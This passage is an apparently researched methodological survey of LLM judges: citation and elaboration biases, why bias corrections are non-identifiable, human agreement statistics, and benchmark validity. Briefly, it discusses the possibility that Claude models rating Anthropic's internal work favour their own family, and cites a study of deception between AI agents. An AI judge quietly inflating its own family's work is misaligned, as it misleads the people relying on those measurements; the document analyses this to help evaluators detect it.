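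Citations have a similar effect on more recent models. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source titles, citation markers and similar material to answers without changing their substance, so the right verdict was a tie. On 200 pairs based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Source labels alone had a strong effect, and extra length could not explain the preference. The judges' explanations usually described the cited answer as better supported or easier to verify.

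The evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to establish a self-preference. They added that a controlled test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

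A more recent but unsigned note, *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, reports that a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader's scores matched the experts' less closely on work by capable OpenAI models, which the note attributes to self-bias. But the experts also agreed with each other less about work by more capable models, so the drop could occur because that work is harder to grade, even if the grader doesn't favor OpenAI models.

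### Why the verdicts fit every explanation

To correct for these preferences, an analyst can add them to the Bradley–Terry model. Let x be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, let c be the judge's bias toward elaboration, and let k be its bias toward the answer it reads first. The chance that the judge prefers A, when A comes first, is then

$$P = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + k\big)$$

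The analyst can estimate k, the effect of order, because the same two answers can be shown in either order. If answer A wins more often when it comes first, its quality can't explain the difference. But an elaborate answer stays elaborate in both orders, so swapping them can't separate its quality from the bonus it gets for elaboration.

Suppose that a judge with no position bias chooses an elaborate answer over a terse one 69% of the time. All of these explanations predict that result:

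| Quality of the elaborate answer | Quality of the terse answer | Bias toward elaboration (c) | Predicted win rate of the elaborate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% |

The elaborate answer could be better than the terse one, equally good, or worse. Each row gives a net advantage of 0.8. If the judge made another 10,000 comparisons, the analyst would know the 69% more precisely but still couldn't tell which row is correct.

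Adding more answers doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues prove this by raising the quality of every elaborate answer by any number δ and lowering c by the same δ. When two elaborate answers meet, both have gained δ, so the gap between them stays the same. When two terse answers meet, nothing has changed. When an elaborate answer meets a terse one, its quality is δ higher and its bonus is δ lower. In symbols,

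$$(s_A + \delta x_A) - (s_B + \delta x_B) + (c-\delta)(x_A - x_B) + k = s_A - s_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + k$$

Every predicted verdict is the same as before, so no set of verdicts can be evidence for one value of c over another. Statisticians call c non-identifiable. The verdicts determine only the position bias k and s + cx, the quality an answer appears to have once its bonus is included.

Xu and colleagues also checked this on real verdicts, using 48 pools of answers judged by four open models. They fixed c at various values, refitted everything else, and measured the fit each time. Within every pool the fit was the same to four decimal places, even in the largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The result follows from the equation, so the pools mainly confirm that the software works as the algebra predicts. It applies to any judge if each answer has its own unknown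 quality and a fixed degree of elaboration. Similar results have long been known in psychometrics, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but people still report "debiased" judge scores as though they had measured the bias.

### A correction that depends on an assumption

Software will still estimate c, because analysts usually add a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. Suppose the analyst assumes that the qualities and c all have a mean of zero, with a variance of 1 for each quality and 10 for c. For the two answers above, the most probable split is then a bias of 0.67 and a quality gap of 0.13, so the analyst would report that the answers are nearly equal. More verdicts would not change this split, because it comes entirely from the two assumed variances.

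With more answers, the prior amounts to assuming that quality and elaboration are uncorrelated. The method treats most of the apparent quality that correlates with elaboration as bias, so it works well when elaboration doesn't improve an answer and badly when better answers are more elaborate.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on answers for which the assumption was true by design. They built pools of 30 answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of their quality. Each pool had five answers with no false statements, and the task was to find them from the judge's verdicts. These are some of the results:

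| Judge | Estimated bias toward elaboration | Best answers found, uncorrected | Best answers found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

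The bias estimates depend on the prior, so they are useful only for comparing judges with one another. The correction improved results by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges. Only two had enough pools for a significance test, and the improvement was significant for both. A majority vote over both orders did not help, because it leaves the preference for elaboration in place. A much simpler method, removing the part of each score that length predicts, did as well as the full model.

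The strongest judges showed little bias toward elaboration, but Xu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on only one pool each. The task was also fairly easy for a judge that knows the facts, since it only had to notice which answers contained something false. And a model can resist one kind of decoration but not another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all the best answers in Xu and colleagues' test, but Zhao and colleagues found that it was among the judges that chose cited answers over identical ones without citations.

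On existing datasets, the correction sometimes made results worse. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human quality scores, and its longer summaries tend to be better. Across 20 articles, the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. It also made results slightly worse on Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked the reference answers. GPT-4 rewards detail, so we can't tell from Nectar whether the longer answers were really better.

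LLMBar gave the opposite result. Some of its question sets pair a good answer with a worse one that looks more attractive. In one such set, people preferred the longer answer in 13% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini did in 40%. Correcting for length and format raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair sign of quality, agreement hardly changed. But Xu and colleagues used the human verdicts to fit this correction, which they didn't do for SummEval. The LLMBar result therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini's preference for length was misleading on these pairs and that labels can correct it, but not that an evaluator without labels could have done the same.

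In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose, and it became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. An evaluator can't calculate this correlation before deciding whether to correct without knowing the true qualities.

### Two ways to supply the missing information

One remedy is to collect a few trusted verdicts, which Xu and colleagues call anchors, from people or a stronger judge. The evaluator then applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. Xu and colleagues tried this on 60 pools, drawing the anchors 100 times for each. With ten or more anchors, the test never allowed a harmful correction. Even with no failures in 60 pools, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

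The test is much worse at allowing the correction where it would help. It did so only 34% of the time with ten anchors and 59% with 40. The 40 anchors cost about ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts on the whole pool, although an evaluator can reuse the result on similar pools. If the anchors come from a stronger judge that also favors elaboration, its verdicts will make a real bias look like a preference for quality.

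The other remedy, which Xu and colleagues call paired rendering, is to show the judge a terse version and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so s cancels and only c and k remain. If a judge with no position bias chooses the elaborate version 82% of the time, c is ln(82/18), or about 1.5. Correcting for c in the earlier example gives the elaborate answer a quality of 1.3, which is lower than the terse answer's 2.0.

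In the proof, δ could go undetected because each answer had its own quality and only one degree of elaboration. Now two versions share one quality, so the quality of the elaborate version cannot be raised alone. In the real pools, the data could distinguish between values of c even with only eight pieces of content, each in two versions. Among values within one unit of the best estimate, the best-fitting one made the verdicts roughly 49,000 times as probable as the worst-fitting one did, and the ratio was far higher in larger pools.

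Paired rendering needs no human verdicts, but the evaluator has to be sure that the elaboration adds nothing of value. If it makes an explanation easier to follow, a judge that prefers it may be right. The method also assumes that elaboration earns roughly the same bonus whatever the content. To apply the method to a judge's preference for its own model family, evaluators would need the same content in two models' styles, which is the problem that Zheng and colleagues described.

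### Debiasing prompts that hide real differences

Many evaluators tell the judge to ignore length, formatting and citations instead of estimating a bias. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a judge that follows this instruction can still detect real differences in quality.

In 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but one gave a complete chain of evidence without citations, and the other had citations but left out a necessary step. Two annotators each judged the complete answer better in 91 pairs. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. Citations had swayed the models when the content was equal or nearly so, but did not outweigh a clear gap in quality.

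Zhao and colleagues then made the instructions stricter in steps. A prompt telling the judge to put correctness first lowered the share of verdicts for the complete answer to 71.5% for Claude and 79.0% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. The rest were ties. If ties count as half a win, the win rate of a system that always gave the complete answer would drop from 100% to about 86% with Claude as the judge. The strictest prompt, which required ties, lowered the share to 11% for Claude and 2% for GPT-5.5. Zhao and colleagues treat that prompt as a stress test, so the results from the correctness-first prompt are more relevant to practice.

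An evaluator could easily miss this loss. The strict prompts stopped judges from choosing worse answers because of their citations, and accuracy stayed at 93% or more when one answer was plainly wrong. A check using only identical answers and obvious errors would therefore have made the strict prompts look successful. The judges' ties were also often correct, agreeing with the human verdicts on another 100 pairs where the difference was so slight that people usually called a tie too.

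Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by splitting the work into two steps. A model first rewrites each answer as a standard record that leaves out the citation display but keeps the conclusion, the reasoning and any gaps in the support. The judge then compares the records. Each of the five judges tested this way chose the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time. The procedure costs more than five times as much as a single verdict. Its success is partly to be expected, because the first step does some of the judging when it explicitly records missing support.

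### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

A judge's preference for its own model family could affect public measures of AI development as well as leaderboards. Governments and companies are debating whether to slow that development, and in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the public several measures of how fast it is happening. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models produced the ratings behind this estimate.

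IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned each task a level of automation on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through assisting, collaborating and leading, to full autonomy. "Leading" means that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. No work reached full autonomy, but over 90% was rated as collaborating or above.

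Much of the work was therefore just below the level that the headline figure counts. Suppose Claude led 20% of the work and collaborated on 70%. A judge that mistook one in eleven collaborative tasks for tasks Claude led would report that Claude led about 26%. Rating more tasks would not reveal the error, for the same reason that more comparisons don't reveal a bias toward elaboration. The ratings could be the same whether Claude led more of the work or the judge rated its role more generously.

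However, if the judge was equally generous throughout, its generosity could not explain most of the rise since February. Something about the work, the records or the judge must have changed. One possibility to rule out is that Claude now writes more of the records and the judge gives more credit to work described in Claude's style.

The separate rating model helps catch mistakes that one Claude model makes and the other doesn't. It gives little protection against a preference they share, and it can't replace evidence that the first model left out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of missing evidence. A system had three passages on the cost of adding a second floor to a house, but answered that they didn't give enough information to determine it. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the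 passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range. Across three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. Similarly, if the first Claude model's account omits an engineer's corrections, using a better rating model won't supply them.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like this one. METR has already had extensive access for a related assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it covers how much AI speeds up research rather than how much of the work AI leads. AI could lead many tasks without making the whole project much faster if people still had to do the slowest ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully retrace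 METR's reasoning.

Using judges from other companies as a further check might add little evidence, even if they agree. As elmerdata reports in *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, Guneet Kohli's study at Apple found that nine frontier models from seven families were worth only about two independent judges, because they made the same mistakes on the same items. If every pair of judges had the same error correlation ρ, nine judges would be worth 9/(1 + 8ρ) independent ones, so two votes would imply a correlation of about 0.44. The best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel.

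A more direct test would adapt paired rendering. Evaluators could make two copies of each task record, one naming Claude and the other naming a different company's model, and remove Claude's characteristic phrasing from both. Higher levels for the copies naming Claude would show that the judge prefers the name. A second pair, one copy with the phrasing and one without, would test whether the judge prefers the style. Neither comparison would detect a judge that overstates the role of AI in general.

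For that, outside evaluators would need to choose tasks at random and have people who hadn't seen Claude's ratings assign the levels, using the original records and interviews with the staff involved. About 400 tasks would be enough to estimate the share led by Claude to within roughly four percentage points. Comparing the two sets of ratings would also show how often Claude had rated collaborative work as "leading" or made the opposite mistake.

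## Human ratings as the standard for judges

Researchers normally validate a judge with human ratings. Several people rate each item, and the researchers combine their ratings into one label, usually the median, mean or majority choice. They then report how closely the judge's ratings match these labels. If three people give a summary 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, the median is 4, and a judge that also gives 4 gets full credit. The result doesn't show that one rater found the summary mediocre and another found it excellent.

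### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people consider 90 of 100 answers good and the judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with them on 90% of the answers without having told a single good answer from a bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur if both sides handed out the same number of passes and fails at random:

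$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge passes everything and people pass 90%, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1, or 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A judge that passes 85 of the 90 answers people pass and 5 of the 10 they fail also agrees with people on 90 answers, but its chance agreement is 0.82, so its kappa is 0.44.

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLMs annotated the same answers, and in one category they all marked nearly every answer "false". So their raw agreement in that category was high, but kappa was low because they disagreed about which answers were the exceptions.

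Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. For a judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9:

| Share of answers that are good | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.14 |

By a common rule of thumb, agreement is strong when kappa is at least 0.60. This judge would meet or miss that threshold depending on which answers it graded.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to ordered scales, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. It is

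$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha is negative when raters disagree more about the same item than random pairing would predict.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, as when a rater skims a proof and misses a wrong sign. Such cases have a single correct label, and pooling ratings helps to find it because careless mistakes tend to differ from rater to rater.

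When a rubric is ambiguous, careful raters can disagree because they are answering different questions. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes instructions that leave out necessary context from instructions that rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". No single correct label exists under such a rubric, but clarifying it may produce one.

Raters can also understand a clear rubric in the same way, read carefully, and still disagree about whether a joke is offensive or a summary is too long. Such cases have no single correct label. The median rating describes the raters' opinions, so a judge that departs from it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

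These causes can't be told apart from agreement figures alone. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. One rater agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), so the study excluded that rater. The rater may have been careless, but a careful rater with a minority view would have produced the same figures. The remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well (average kappa 0.68). Much of the disagreement was therefore about how big a difference had to be to count, which a clearer rubric could have settled.

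*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read as they chose between two answers. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed had more often gone back and forth between the two answers at least twice, which looks more like indecision than carelessness.

Sometimes human raters disagree so much that their labels can't serve as a standard. In an astronomy pilot for *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human readers agreed on 41–44% of labels, with a kappa of 0.17. The plan is to use fewer labels, define them by conditions that raters can check, and measure human agreement again before scoring any judge.

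### Raters who can choose only one answer

Most rating tasks make people choose one option even if they think two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge. "Rating indeterminacy" refers to cases where a rater could consider more than one rating correct.

Suppose a website's policy is to remove any comment that a reader could reasonably find toxic. Of 100 comments, 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless, and 30 could be read either way. Human raters who must pick one label see both readings of those 30 and pick "not toxic". Judge A also detects both readings but labels the comments "toxic". Judge B detects only the harmless reading and labels them "not toxic".

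| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's single choices | 70% | 100% |
| Agreement when everyone lists all reasonable ratings | 100% | 70% |
| Comments wrongly left on the site | 0 | 30 |

The usual validation would select judge B, although judge A does what the website wants.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial LLMs and 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. They asked each LLM both for a single rating and for every rating that could reasonably apply. They then selected judges by various measures of agreement and checked how well those judges filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by the standard methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the full sets of reasonable ratings.

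The 31% partly depends on an assumption. The existing datasets contained only people's single choices and did not show which other ratings they would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues therefore assumed a range of values for the chance that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They based the range on what they had observed in LLMs. For the fluency of summaries, this chance varied from 0.1 to 0.53 between judges. If people rarely see a second reasonable option, the best of the usual measures does nearly as well as the new one.

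The remedy takes fairly little work. Where possible, the evaluator adds a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Otherwise, raters can give both a single choice and every rating they consider reasonable for a small sample of items. In the experiments, about 100 such items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

### When a judge seems to beat people

Researchers often argue that a judge is good enough because it agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), for example, reports 95.7% agreement between its LLM annotator and experts, against 92.6% among the experts. That study compared the LLM with each expert separately, but many others compare the judge with a pooled label, which gives the judge an advantage.

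If each person's rating is the item's quality plus random noise, and quality and noise have equal variance, two people's ratings correlate at 0.50. A judge exactly as noisy as a person correlates at 0.65 with the average of six people, because averaging removes much of their noise. Comparing these two correlations makes the judge look clearly better than a human rater when it is only equally good.

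He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this by giving people the same advantage. They hold out each rater in turn and compare that person's ratings with the median of the others. They applied this to three software benchmarks whose creators had released the individual ratings:

- 1,163 summaries of code, each rated by three people, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge
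- 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change, each rated by six people, with GPT-4 as the judge
- 124 pieces of code, each rated for readability by nine students, with Mistral Large as the judge

These were the best judges in the original studies, or in the case of readability the best one available through a company's interface. Some of the overall alphas were as follows:

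| What people rated | People with one another | Held-out person with the others' median | Judge with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary's content, Java code | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Summary's content, Python code | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The judges do worse than a held-out person on readability and on explaining in commit messages why a change was made, although the usual comparison makes them seem better than people on both. The gap with the held-out person is small for commit messages, and for readability it could be due to chance.

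An overall figure also mixes easy items with disputed ones, so He and colleagues grouped the items by how much people agreed. All six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of commit messages for "what" and 21% for "why". Their scores differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale for about half of the messages.

Most of GPT-4's apparent lead over people on the disputed "why" messages came from comparing it with the median of people's ratings, while comparing people with one another. GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, and people's alpha with one another was 0.40. When each person was held out and compared with the median of the others, people's alpha rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

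On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still led when compared with a held-out person. Its alpha for content was 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the human figures were close to zero. However, He and colleagues had chosen these summaries because the three raters all disagreed. This guaranteed low agreement among those raters, even if some of their disagreement was only carelessness. GPT-4-turbo's ratings played no part in the selection, so its alpha wasn't lowered in the same way.

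They tested this explanation by putting a person in the judge's place. A summary counted as disputed if two of the raters disagreed about it, and the third rater acted as the judge. That person also appeared to beat the other two, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python. Since an ordinary rater gets a larger lead in the same position, GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence of superhuman judgement.

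To compare many judges, He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings, D the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and R the same distance for a scorer that picks ratings at random in the proportions people use. Then

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum w\,(R - D)}{\sum w\,(R - C)}, \qquad w = \max(0,\, R - C)$$

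A judge that scores at random gets 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to one another gets 1. An item's weight w is highest when people agree on its rating. If people use all five points of a scale equally often, an item they rate 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one they rate 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one they rate 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0.

Newer models did not consistently get closer to the human ratings:

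| HCA | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary's content, Java | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Summary's conciseness, Java | 0.29 | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The comparison somewhat favours the old judges because the original studies had chosen them, and in some cases their prompts, for doing well on these same items. He and colleagues reused the prompts unchanged. Even so, the negative scores for conciseness are striking. The new models may be applying a different definition of "concise", in which case a clearer rubric would help more than a better model.

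He et al. recommend that people continue to review disputed items. This makes sense when the reviewer has the authority to settle the dispute, but otherwise the review only adds another opinion.

### When raters agree on the wrong answer

All of these methods measure how closely a judge's ratings match people's, so none can detect a mistake that people share. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI agents, illustrates the problem. Two human annotators gave the same answer to yes-or-no questions about a transcript 68% of the time, but annotators agreed with the automated scorer 75% of the time.

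If everyone's mistakes are independent and equally likely for "yes" and "no", these figures imply that people are right 80% of the time and the scorer about 92%, making the scorer more accurate than the people checking it. But every agreement figure would be the same if, on a tenth of the questions, people and the scorer all chose the wrong answer as often as they choose the right one on the rest. The scorer's accuracy would then be only 83% and people's 74%.

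Adding raters can make a shared mistake worse. If each person has a 60% chance of accepting a fluent but wrong answer, a majority of five raters will accept it 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 will accept it 85% of the time. A judge's correct rejection of the answer will then usually be counted as a false rejection.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers from doctors and from an LLM. Physicians had already labelled the LLM's answers as high or low in accuracy. On average, participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. A judge could therefore match the pooled ratings of such people without rejecting the inaccurate advice.

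Another experiment, in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an explanation helps people notice mistakes. Nineteen students judged a model's answers to competition mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The students had passed a placement test and earned more for accurate judgements, but could not use scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgements in each condition, this drop could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations misled anyone. It does suggest that they gave the students little help, even though one would expect to find the mistake in a wrong answer's reasoning.

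*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared empathy ratings by crowd workers, people recruited online for small tasks, with ratings by experts. The median weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts near misses as smaller errors, was 0.33. Crowd workers gave higher ratings than the experts did. One explanation is that they judged whether the writer seemed to mean well rather than what the message expressed. Hiring more crowd workers would not correct this upward bias.

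Raters can also share a bias with the judge. In the small qualitative study *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to rate dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible, and missed some factual errors. Zhao and colleagues found a similar preference for citations in LLM judges. If people and a judge both reward citations, they will agree more often, which makes the judge look more valid. But a bias can affect people and LLMs to different degrees. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels showing the source of an argument affected people's judgements of fallacies more than LLMs'.

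Choosing better-informed raters improves the standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reanalysed labelling tasks from 14 papers and compared labels from LLMs and crowd workers with those of human coders. LLMs agreed with the coders more than crowd workers did, with an average alpha of 0.329 against 0.199. An evaluator who used the crowd's labels as the standard could therefore have marked down an LLM for agreeing with the better-informed coders. But 0.329 is also low, and *Beyond Agreement* (2025) warns that even high agreement can hide superficial judgements when raters share biases or lack expertise.

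Where correct answers exist, evaluators can test the raters directly by inserting a mistake into some of these answers, without changing the style, and mixing the answers into the rating task. The share of planted mistakes that raters catch estimates their specificity. If they catch only half, their labels are a poor standard for a judge of accuracy, even if the raters agree closely with each other.

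### When human judgement is part of the property

For some properties, people's judgements are part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so it makes little sense to say that all the relevant people are wrong. If every programmer who works on a piece of code finds it hard to read, then it is hard to read. Whether a patch is acceptable to a project depends on the project's maintainers, even though METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches they reviewed. An explanation that confuses its user hasn't helped that user, whatever an expert thinks of it.

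This is a good reply to the objection, but it applies only to the judgements of the people the answer is meant to help. A crowd worker who rates an answer for helpfulness is guessing what someone else needs. Even the user may change their mind. A patient who finds medical advice helpful on Monday may learn on Friday that it was wrong, and would then probably withdraw the rating. The first rating was therefore a prediction about helpfulness and could be mistaken.

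A recorded rating may not express a stable opinion either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with a random baseline. Most people were more consistent than the baseline, but consistency varied gradually from person to person. There was no separate group of bad raters to remove, so an evaluator would have to decide how much inconsistency to accept.

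"Helpfulness" usually combines properties that need different standards. Patients can say whether medical advice is clear and answers their question, but physicians have to judge whether it is correct. If an evaluator collects only overall ratings from patients, a judge trained to match them can learn to pass incorrect advice that is clear and reassuring.

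## Checking whether a benchmark measures what its name says

Medical advice can be clear and wrong, so an evaluator may want one score for accuracy and another for clarity. Two scores with different names can still measure much the same thing, for example if a judge gives confident, well-organised answers higher marks on both. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a check for this problem, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The evaluator measures two or more properties, each with two or more methods, and compares the correlations among all the resulting scores.

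### Two properties and two methods

Suppose an LLM judge and a panel of people both score many systems for accuracy and clarity, and that the real properties correlate at 0.30. Each score combines the property, the scorer's liking for the system's style, and noise:

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{property} + b \times \text{style preference} + \text{noise}$$

All the quantities except the noise have a variance of 1. For the judge, a is 0.6 and b is 0.7. For people, a is 0.8 and b is 0.3. If the judge's taste in style has nothing to do with people's taste or with either property, the correlations are:

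| | Accuracy, judge | Clarity, judge | Accuracy, people | Clarity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, judge | (0.85) | | | |
| Clarity, judge | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Accuracy, people | 0.48 | 0.14 | (0.73) | |
| Clarity, people | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.28 | (0.73) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The two correlations of 0.48 compare the judge's and people's scores for the same property, so they are convergent evidence. The correlation of 0.60 compares the judge's scores for two different properties. It is twice the real correlation between those properties because the judge's style bias affects both scores and adds 0.49 (0.7 squared) to their correlation.

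Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The convergent correlations, which are between different methods' scores for the same property, should be well above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between different properties measured by different methods, and here 0.48 is well above 0.14. The third criterion is that they should exceed the correlations between different properties measured by the same method. People's scores meet it, since their correlation of 0.28 is below 0.48, but the judge's scores fail it, with a correlation of 0.60. Finally, the properties should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, which can only be checked with at least three properties.

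An evaluator who had only the judge's scores would see a correlation of 0.60 and might conclude that accurate systems are usually clear, with no way to tell that the correlation is mostly due to style. The judge's scores are also more reliable than the people's, because in classical test theory a consistent preference is part of the true score.

The check works only if the methods are really different. If people's taste in style correlated at 0.5 with the judge's, all four correlations between the judge and people would rise by about 0.1, and the judge would look more valid than it is. This could easily happen, since people and LLM judges both tend to reward citations.

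### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Nobody designed existing benchmarks to fill such a matrix, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the idea. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored too much alike and four whose results depended heavily on output format. For each pair of remaining benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the models, which is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

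Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that tests with the same name measure the same thing, and the jangle fallacy to assume that tests with different names measure different things. Desai and colleagues found reason to worry about both in AI benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as bias or refusal, often had correlations near or below zero. Among capability benchmarks, those for reasoning correlated with those for knowledge about as strongly as with one another, and only summarisation was distinct from the rest.

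The weak correlations don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. "Bias" may cover several largely unrelated things, so two good tests of different kinds of bias could disagree. Some safety benchmarks also correlated as expected. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models turn down harmless requests.

Desai and colleagues also looked for the method effect that raised the judge's correlation to 0.60 in the example. Using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they estimated how well a shared label and a shared format predict the correlation between two benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, free text scored by exact match, and free text scored by an LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, the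 format coefficient rose to 0.526, and a shared label no longer predicted a higher correlation. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the refusal benchmarks that used a judge.

The judges' preferences may not have caused the similarity, because writing a full answer is also a different task from picking a letter. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators could have people score the same free-text answers, as in the worked example.

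### A bias test that follows reasoning

The best-known benchmark in the study, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. In one of its questions, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to choose who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "can't be determined." A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly and doesn't notice that the information is missing.

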